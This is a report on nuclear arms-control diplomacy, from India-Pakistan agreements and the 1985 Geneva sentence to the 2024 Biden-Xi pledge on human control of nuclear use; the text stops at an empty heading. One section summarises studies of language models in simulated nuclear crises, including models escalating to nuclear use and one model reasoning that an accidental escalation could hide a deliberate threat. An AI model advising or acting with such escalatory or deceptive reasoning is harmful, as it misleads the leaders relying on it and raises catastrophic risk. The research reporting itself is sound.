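The accident fell under a 1991 agreement, in which the two countries promised to investigate any accidental violation of airspace promptly and to tell the other air force the results "without delay". The political scientist Christopher Clary, in War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, thinks India's silence broke this promise. Clary also suggests borrowing from the 1994 detargeting pledges by setting missiles to fly to an empty area, such as the Thar desert, unless a crew chooses otherwise. The newer agreements did not cover the accident. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*,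 contrasts India's delay with the 2005 duty to announce missile tests, but that duty applies only to planned tests of ballistic missiles. The 2007 agreement deals with nuclear weapons, and this missile was unarmed.

### Four days of fighting in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, later said that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart soon after, but that Pakistan had rebuffed him. Drone, missile and artillery attacks followed the strikes.

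The two officers talked on 10 May, the fourth day of the fighting, after India had hit several Pakistani air bases and Pakistan had fired at Indian ones. According to India's foreign secretary, the Pakistani officer called at 3.35 pm Indian time, and the two agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. The ceasefire held after some violations that night. The call brought about a ceasefire quickly, but only once both governments wanted one.

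Outside states were much more active than in 2022. JD Vance, the American vice-president, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, telephoned leaders on both sides, and Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter directly. Dunya News' *NCA adviser says India's policies threaten strategic stability in South Asia* (2026) reports that Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, said in October 2026 that Indian aggression had brought the region close to nuclear devastation. He was defending Pakistan's nuclear forces in the same speech, so his account is not neutral.

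The fighting also tested the 1988 agreement. One of the bases India struck, at Sargodha, is near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts suspect that Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. Outsiders do not know whether the hills are on Pakistan's list. When rumours spread that India had bombed them, an Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. There is no good evidence that India broke the agreement. It is also hard to show that the agreement restrained India, because fear of radiation or of a nuclear reply would have been reason enough to avoid such a target.

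### Do agreements only follow good relations?

Sceptics argue that rivals sign agreements like these when they are already getting on, so the calm cannot be credited to the agreements. The timing partly supports this. The foreign secretaries' hotline and the agreements of 2005 and 2007 all came from one period of talks that began in 2004, and the two countries have made no new nuclear agreement since. The agreements did not bring lasting friendship either. Iqbal Akhund, an adviser to Bhutto, recalled of the 1988 opening that "in the end, it came to nothing".

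But India and Pakistan usually turned to such measures under outside pressure or when a crisis loomed, according to *Through the Sands of Time*, a history of the 1988 agreement (Akhtar and Neog, 2024). The promise of 1985 followed years of fear about air strikes, the airspace agreement came a year after the Kashmir crisis of 1990, and the Lahore meeting followed the nuclear tests. In these cases fear gave the two governments a reason to negotiate, and their leaders were able to sign when relations improved.

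The exchange of lists suggests that countries can keep an agreement going without good relations. Akhtar and Neog see "foundational trust" in the unbroken record of exchanges. A simpler explanation is that the exchange requires almost nothing of either side and neither would gain by stopping. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the region's rivers, had also survived several wars, but India suspended it after the Pahalgam attack. India lies upstream, so suspending the treaty puts pressure on Pakistan. Withholding a list of reactors would create no such pressure, and might suggest that India was planning to attack Pakistan's reactors.

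New agreements are harder to reach. In June 2026 former officials, retired officers and politicians from both countries met in Colombo to discuss communication in a crisis. Serving foreign ministry officials also attended, which was unusual for unofficial talks, according to Yousaf's *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (2026). In August the Indian government said that participants in such meetings act in a private capacity (Hindustan Times, *Govt says Track-2 dialogues with Pakistan outside its purview*, 2026). A month later Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, wrote that relations were "perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947" (The Straits Times, *India-Pakistan ties*, 2026).

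## "A nuclear war cannot be won": one sentence from Geneva in 1985 to Shenzhen in 2026

At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Leaders of nuclear-armed states have since repeated the sentence, most recently on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin included it in a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The sentence creates no legal duty and specifies no particular action.

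Governments have acted very differently after endorsing the sentence. Two years after Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. In January 2022 the leaders of five nuclear-armed states repeated the sentence, and seven weeks later Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine. In Shenzhen the three presidents also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but by late November their governments had not planned a first meeting.

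### Geneva, November 1985

Reagan had used the sentence in a radio address in April 1982 and again in his January 1984 State of the Union address, when he spoke directly to the Soviet people. In 1982 American newspapers had reported on a secret Pentagon plan for US forces to "prevail" in a long nuclear war, and some Soviet military writers had discussed victory in similar terms. By saying that nobody could win, Reagan was rejecting a view that some of his own officials seemed to hold.

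Before the 1985 Geneva summit, American and Soviet leaders had not held a summit for six years, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020). Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry negotiated the joint statement through the last night and finished at about six in the morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

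In the final text, published by the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan and Gorbachev immediately followed the sentence by stressing the importance of preventing any war between their countries, "whether nuclear or conventional", and saying they would not seek military superiority. The Shenzhen declaration contains neither commitment.

The two leaders acknowledged that "serious differences" remained. Much of the rest of the statement lists work for their officials, and a good deal of that work produced results.

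| What the leaders agreed in Geneva | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Seek early progress on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles | Treaty signed in December 1987 |
| Seek early progress on 50 percent cuts in nuclear arms | START treaty signed in July 1991 |
| Study centres to reduce nuclear risk | Centres in Washington and Moscow, opened in April 1988 |
| Help to finish a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building in Europe | Agreement in September 1986 on notice and inspection of large exercises |
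| Speed up work on a ban on chemical weapons | Global convention, opened for signature in January 1993 |
| Visit each other's countries | Summits in Washington in 1987 and Moscow in 1988 |
| Cooperate on nuclear fusion | ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in France |

### The road to the 1987 missile treaty

Intermediate-range missiles were among the most feared weapons of the early 1980s because they gave so little warning. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, which could hit any city in western Europe. The United States responded by stationing cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles there from late 1983. A Pershing II fired from West Germany could have reached Soviet territory in around ten minutes.

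Talks on intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons and space weapons had begun in Geneva in March 1985, eight months before the summit. They were stuck because the Soviet side would not accept large cuts unless Reagan gave up his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. The summit statement suggested a way around this by endorsing the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which the two sides could conclude without settling everything else.

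In Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on much deeper cuts, but parted without a deal because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the missile shield to laboratories. In February 1987 he offered to treat intermediate-range missiles separately, and he and Reagan signed the resulting treaty in Washington on 8 December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

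The sentence deserves little of the credit for the INF Treaty. Moscow wanted the American missiles out of Europe, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. But the Geneva statement gave negotiators already at work a narrower goal and the public backing of both leaders, and it committed the leaders to meet again. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

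### How leaders repeated the sentence from 1987 to 2022

Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence at their later summits in Washington and Moscow. In Washington they also told their negotiators to finish START, "preferably in time for signature" at a summit in the first half of 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*. The negotiators missed that date by three years. In Moscow in 1988 they called the sentence their "solemn conviction", according to the version reproduced by Alpha History.

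Russia tried without success to get Trump's first administration to reaffirm the sentence jointly. Joe Biden agreed to do so when he met Putin in Geneva in June 2021. Their short statement also announced a dialogue on strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which neither side has a reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. Officials met in July and September 2021 and set up two working groups, one on the aims of future arms control and the other on weapons and actions with strategic effects. By the third meeting, in January 2022, Russian troops were massing near Ukraine and Moscow was demanding that NATO stop expanding. The United States ended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine.

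On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom issued the sentence together for the first time. These are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. They had prepared the statement for a conference to review the treaty, where other members were likely to complain about slow disarmament, but the pandemic delayed the conference. The leaders also called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their foremost responsibilities and said they intended to keep looking for diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontations.

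Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. That morning Putin warned countries that might interfere of consequences they had never experienced, and three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. The invasion was consistent with the sentence, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia attacked it with conventional ones. The threats are harder to reconcile with it, because if Putin believed the sentence he had just endorsed, he was threatening to start a war he thought nobody could win.

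Defenders of Russian policy would answer that deterrence always works this way, and they have a point, because American, British and French deterrence also depends on threatening a war that nobody could win. The sentence does not define when such a threat is acceptable, and the five leaders did not try to do so in January 2022.

The sentence reappeared that autumn, when Western governments feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. On 2 November 2022, Russia's foreign ministry issued a statement reaffirming the January declaration. Twelve days later, Biden and Xi met in Bali. According to the American readout, they agreed that a nuclear war should never be fought and can never be won, and they opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

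### Arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty could be extended only once, by up to five years, and Biden and Putin did so in 2021. Putin stopped Russia's participation in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said Russia would stay within the limits.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. His offer did not include inspections. Trump told reporters in October that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never accepted it. On the day the treaty expired, he called for "a new, improved and modernized" treaty instead. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* reports that he wants such a deal to include China.

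American critics of Putin's offer thought the United States might need more deployed warheads to deter Russia and China at once, and objected that it could not inspect Russian bases. Supporters replied that a year of restraint would have had little downside, since neither country could expand its forces much in that time, and would have kept some limits in place while negotiators worked on a successor.

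Trump has sought three-way talks with Russia and China since his first term. In June 2020 his negotiators in Vienna set out Chinese flags in front of empty seats, although China had never agreed to come. Beijing argues that its arsenal, which is less than an eighth the size of the American or the Russian one, is far too small for joint reductions. Equal limits near the American or Russian level would let China keep building, and equal percentage cuts would leave it as far behind as before. China therefore wants the United States and Russia to cut first.

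Russia prefers a third arrangement. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia and the United States should be the ones to discuss arms control, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Moscow has also long argued that any wider talks should include Britain and France.

On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". He said the Chinese say they would stop if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. The Arms Control Association quotes him as adding that a country needs only about ten, but that deep cuts would be "a hard thing" for him. If the 2,000 came from the American military stockpile of about 3,700, the United States would still have nearly three times as many warheads as China. Chinese officials have not published any such offer, so it is unclear whether Trump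 was describing a real proposal or a passing remark.

### The four points of the Shenzhen declaration

Xi hosted the meeting during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, 41 years to the day after Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva. It was the first three-way summit between the countries' leaders.

Washington and Beijing both published the declaration, each with its own country first in the title. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) calls Xi "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title, while China's English version uses "President". The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) is less than a page long. It has four numbered points after a commitment to "maintaining strategic stability and international security".

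1. **United Nations reform.** The three countries committed to reform the UN so that it can respond better to global problems, but did not name a reform. All three can veto any amendment to the UN Charter.
2. **Fuel.** They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products. The war with Iran had repeatedly shut the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Middle East's oil.
3. **The International Criminal Court.** The presidents agreed that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction and stressed the immunity of state officials. The court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023, and Trump's administration has imposed sanctions on its officials.
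4. **Nuclear weapons.** The presidents repeated the sentence and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and on proliferation.

The fourth point gives no date, agenda or list of participants, and it does not create a working group. It also combines two subjects, one considerably harder than the other. The three have often managed to discuss how to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, even when they disagreed about the method. Reducing nuclear risks would require them to talk about their own forces.

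AI does not appear anywhere in the declaration, although Trump and Xi discussed it separately in Shenzhen.

### What the leaders and their critics said

Putin told a press conference afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that no one would force the three countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the part of the press conference that the Russian newspaper Zavtra (2026) printed, he said that the leaders had reached a mutual understanding on several subjects, if not an agreement, and that he had most liked an unplanned discussion after the prepared speeches. Asked whether the United States could be trusted to keep its agreements, he replied that having agreements is better than having none, even if the parties do not fully carry them out.

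Xi was more optimistic, saying there was "hope for peace" as long as dialogue continued (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026). His foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a "new paradigm" for relations among the three countries and said they would stay in touch at working level. That was the closest any of them came to saying who would do the work, but Wang was talking about the whole summit, not specifically about nuclear risk.

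Reaction outside the three governments was cooler. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation "positive" and added, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy." He told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the text as a recycled vow and noted that it names none of the wars then under way. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 statement had at least mentioned Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were still fighting. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research group, thought the attack on international courts was the most interesting part.

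In remarks released before the meeting, Xi used the sentence himself and said that countries should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, but he did not repeat China's usual condition about American and Russian cuts. That omission may be the most hopeful sign for arms control. It could mean that China is now willing to talk sooner, or it could be a host's courtesy in a short speech. Trump's story about the 2,000 warheads suggests it was courtesy, because if the story is accurate, China was still asking for American cuts in private.

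There is a little more evidence that China will talk when it has a specific reason. In 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

### Since the summit

Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. On 20 November, the day after the summit, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it could become "a certain starting point", but he saw no grounds for saying formal arms control talks would begin soon, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. According to the business newspaper Kommersant (2026), he added that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Russia has long wanted talks to cover missile defence and long-range conventional weapons as well, which would make any agenda harder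 to settle.

Ryabkov was answering a question about arms control, and the declaration promises only a dialogue on risks, so he was not necessarily contradicting his president. The Russian news site Life.ru (2026) reported that Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy adviser, said on 25 November that the three foreign ministries would continue work on the dialogue and could arrange further contacts themselves, but had not yet planned any three-way consultations on nuclear risk. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could set a date for consultations, though Russia would have to agree to it.

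### Does repeating the sentence matter?

Sceptics note that Putin endorsed the sentence in January 2022 and put nuclear forces on alert in February, so it does not seem to restrain a leader who sees an advantage in making threats. The sentence is also compatible with almost any nuclear policy. All three countries in Shenzhen are modernising their arsenals, and China is the only one of them that promises not to use nuclear weapons first. In November 2024 Putin approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use them. Even a general who expected one small nuclear strike to frighten an enemy into surrender could accept the sentence by arguing that a single strike is not a nuclear war.

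The best case for the sentence also comes from 2022. When Russian officials wanted to calm fears that autumn, they could reaffirm a text that Putin had already approved, which is easier than announcing that their president had changed his mind. China could object to nuclear threats in general terms without openly criticising Russia. Nobody can show that the sentence affected any decision about using a nuclear weapon. Russia also had military reasons to hold back, and Washington had privately warned Moscow of severe consequences. But the sentence gave governments wording to return to during a dangerous period, without requiring any of them to give anything up.

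The sentence probably conveyed more in 1985 than it does now. Each side then suspected the other of planning to win a nuclear war, so it was news that a Soviet and an American leader would jointly reject the idea of victory. Governments have since repeated the sentence so often that another repetition reveals little about what they believe. Omitting it might reveal more. If Trump, Xi and Putin had discussed nuclear weapons and refused to repeat it, other governments would reasonably have been alarmed.

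The situations in 1985 and 2022 differed mainly in what the leaders wanted and what negotiations they already had in place. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted fewer missiles, and they had delegations in Geneva that could turn a phrase in the statement into treaty articles. The five leaders' statement of January 2022 started no negotiations, and the separate American-Russian dialogue was barely six months old. That dialogue did not survive the war in Ukraine, although the 1988 requirement to announce missile launches did.

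In Shenzhen the presidents had no negotiation under way and did not agree on who should take part in one, so their declaration is closer to the 2022 statement than to the 1985 one. One modest subject they could discuss is launch notices, which China has agreed to exchange with Russia but not with the United States. Starting there would not require China to accept a limit on its arsenal or the United States to give up any weapons.

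## Biden and Xi, 2023 to 2024: humans, not AI, decide on nuclear use

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (The Public's Radio, 2024). The presidents signed nothing, but each government published the promise in its own account of the meeting, in almost the same words.

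Over the previous year, American and Chinese officials had held one meeting on arms control and one on AI, and neither led to a second while Biden was in office. The promise is a single sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader before that decision, where militaries are more likely to use AI.

### Woodside and Geneva

A pledge on AI and nuclear weapons had seemed close a year earlier. Two sources told the South China Morning Post that Biden and Xi would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, described the expected pledge as a landmark agreement. The presidents met shortly afterwards, on 15 November 2023, at Woodside, south of San Francisco, but announced no such ban.

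They agreed to hold talks instead. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, did not say what the talks would cover. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and warned that several Chinese agencies were competing to lead on AI. These included the Cyberspace Administration, which writes the domestic rules, and the science ministry, which had led China's delegation to an AI safety summit in Britain.

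The United States and China held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, chaired them with Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. The US Department of Commerce also took part. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, so the officials who knew most about military AI were probably absent.

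The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and wanted the United Nations to lead in setting global rules for AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese readout, summed up the result as "no agreement or material outcome". Neither side announced a date for another round of talks.

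The US government was already asking for the nuclear pledge separately. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia twelve days before the Geneva meeting to match the declarations that the United States, Britain and France had made.

### The arms control meeting of November 2023

The two governments had also tried to discuss nuclear weapons directly. On 6 November 2023, nine days before Woodside, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. The Chinese side said dialogue had to rest on "mutual respect", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. At Woodside the presidents said working-level consultations on arms control would continue, but China later declined to hold another round, citing American arms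 transfers to Taiwan.

Other contacts with the American military went ahead. China had cut several of them off in August 2022 and agreed at Woodside to restore them. By the Lima meeting, the two sides had again held defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings, and their regional commanders had been in touch. Huang and colleagues write that Beijing habitually withholds defence contacts to show displeasure and then offers to resume them as a concession. In 2024 it withheld only the nuclear talks. A sentence about AI and nuclear weapons did not require China to reopen those talks, which may have made it easier to accept.

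### The readouts from Lima, line by line

Three official accounts cover what Biden and Xi agreed on AI in Lima. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), marked 8.28 am on 17 November, and a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), three and a half hours later.

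| Subject | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI talks | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" |
| Risks of AI systems | Leaders affirmed the need to address them and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | Leaders affirmed the need to deal with them and make AI safer |
| International cooperation on AI | Improve it | Enhance it | Enhance it |
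| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed" the same need | Leaders "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI in general | Consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Consider the risks seriously and take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

All three accounts include the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Only the verb before it differs, and the change from "affirmed" to "stressed" in one English version of a Chinese text is probably not significant.

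The accounts are less consistent on AI risks and military AI. China's main readout included the nuclear sentence but left out both of these points. The overview included them, in words close to the American ones. Beijing has not explained the omission, which could have been deliberate or a result of shortening the text. Either way, the nuclear sentence is the better documented of the two military promises. The military AI promise is also too vague to test, since neither government defined "prudent" or "responsible".

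After the meeting, a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether China's position had moved in the negotiations. He answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The matching wording from Washington and Beijing also suggests that officials had agreed on the sentence beforehand. The Lima meeting therefore produced an agreed sentence but no joint document.

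According to the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, human control was the notable addition to the American readout, and the rest largely repeated the one from Woodside. Neither government repeated the Geneva sentence about nuclear war, although Biden and Xi had endorsed a version of it in Bali. Xi used similar wording to tell Biden that a new Cold War "should not be fought and cannot be won".

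### What the sentence covers

The sentence does not mention AI, but both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan called it a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". In that context, it mainly means that a machine must not decide to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger with no AI in it. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had human control, so neither was promising to change anything.

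The United States could keep its promise and still start a nuclear war over a false alarm like the one in June 1980. With newer equipment, software might merge satellite and radar data and report, with high confidence, that 200 missiles are on their way. A second program might rank the possible responses and put a prompt counterattack first. If the president, with only a few minutes to decide, trusted the assessment and gave the order, a human would still have controlled the decision. Biden's 2022 policy also covered the warnings that inform the president's decision. The Lima sentence does not, and it is not publicly known whether the Americans asked for more.

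The sentence also does not specify which human decides, or when. A leader could authorise a general or a submarine captain in advance to fire if the capital were destroyed, and a human would still make the decision. It is harder to classify a system that a leader switches on during a crisis and that then launches by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the government. The leader could argue that he made the decision when he turned it on. The Soviet Perimeter system left the final launch step to a few officers in a bunker. Most people would expect the pledge to forbid a version without those officers, but the wording does not clearly do so.

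The sentence on nuclear use does not cover conventional weapons, even when they could set off a nuclear crisis. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American targeting software might identify a DF-26 launcher as a conventional threat and recommend striking it, and Chinese commanders might take the strike as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Only the line about prudent development of military AI applies here, and it does not specify whether an American officer should fire.

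Such narrow wording is defensible. Militaries have used computers in early warning for decades and want better ones, so a promise to keep AI out of warning or planning would have forced each side to discuss systems it keeps secret. Neither side had to reveal anything to promise that humans would make the final decision, but this also means that neither can check whether the other has kept its word.

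### How AI models advise and act in simulated crises

A pledge that permits AI advice is less reassuring if the advice is bad. Researchers have begun to test this with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a tournament at King's College London between three of them: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of an invented nuclear-armed state. Every pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

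On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation raised a nuclear-level move by one to three steps to simulate an accident, and revealed the change only to the side that made the move.

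At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war, both times because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another, which makes it hard to test before a crisis.

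The accidents are particularly relevant because the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to tell each other immediately about theirs. In one game, a model's output included the reasoning that its rival did not know an escalation had been accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

The 95 percent figure should not be read as a forecast, because the rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory automatically, which helps explain why no model made a concession. Some scenarios also included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the states and victory conditions were artificial. He had no human players for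 comparison, and his models made decisions instead of advising someone else.

A larger study from August 2026 comes closer to testing how models advise states. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action to a particular state. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. It could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the state and the wording and put every question to each model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

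All the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of the escalation answers. They recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. The same model often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistent models were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

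The wording of the question also affected the models' recommendations. When the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by about eight percentage points, and the rates for GPT and another Chinese model, GLM, rose by about four. The state being advised made a bigger difference, with an average rate across the models of 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

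This study also has weaknesses. Every question was in English, and no human experts answered them. The models could not recommend consulting allies or waiting for more information, which a good adviser might well suggest. In a small follow-up test that let them answer "none of the above", they chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's tournament, but like the other models it almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. This is partly because a game of many turns offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. The setting probably also mattered, since players in the tournament carried their losses from turn to turn under rules that punished restraint, while the benchmark started afresh with each question. Neither study included a human who could reject the advice, so they cannot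 show how a president would respond to it. They do give good reason to doubt that a leader could soundly base a decision on one answer from one model late in a crisis, which the Lima sentence would allow.

### An easy promise that China had not made before

Before the Woodside meeting, an expert told Breaking Defense that nobody wants AI-controlled nuclear weapons and that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Sullivan largely agreed in Lima, saying he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of the weapons to AI. Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep this power. A ruler who guards his control over the army is unlikely to let software start a nuclear war, so on this view the two presidents gave up an option neither of them wanted.

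But if the promise was so easy to make, China's delay is odd. China had resisted a public declaration until Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Xi could have agreed at Woodside, or his government could have answered Dean's appeal in May 2024. China may have disliked joining a declaration that its rivals had written, or it may have withheld the promise to trade it for something else, as it has done with military contacts. Neither explanation is established. Either would mean that China saw some value in withholding the promise, which would make obtaining it an achievement, though a small one.

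Sullivan defended the statement by arguing that it was dangerous in the longer term for two large nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and that "you need to start somewhere". He did not predict any further steps and said these would be up to China. Renshaw and Hunnicutt also wrote, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, that it was unclear whether more talks would follow.

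The critics are right that the promise is not known to have stopped any plan, but Sullivan has the better argument about its use in diplomacy. American officials obtained a sentence about nuclear weapons that they can quote back to Beijing, at a time when China was refusing to discuss its nuclear forces. There may also be time to build on it. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for agreements made now to stay relevant for years, even if the technology moves much faster.

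### The pledge since January 2025

Two months before Donald Trump took office, a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly withdrawn the statement, and in August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still counted both among the governments that have said humans will stay in control. But there is no public record of the two jointly repeating the Lima sentence since January 2025. Trump and Xi could have done so in Shenzhen in November 2026, when their declaration with Vladimir Putin restated the 1985 Geneva sentence, but they omitted the Lima one. The spoken understanding that the American side reported from the same visit concerns AI in military decisions more broadly. It may include nuclear weapons, but without an agreed text, outsiders cannot tell whether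 it reaffirms what Biden and Xi accepted.

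## Trump and Xi, 2025 to 2026: an AI dialogue, an incident channel and a spoken understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026. At the third meeting, in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Both governments published these commitments. After the fourth meeting, in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But China's official account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

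The incident channel is the more concrete result, but neither government has said publicly which incidents it covers or who will answer a message.

### Busan and Beijing

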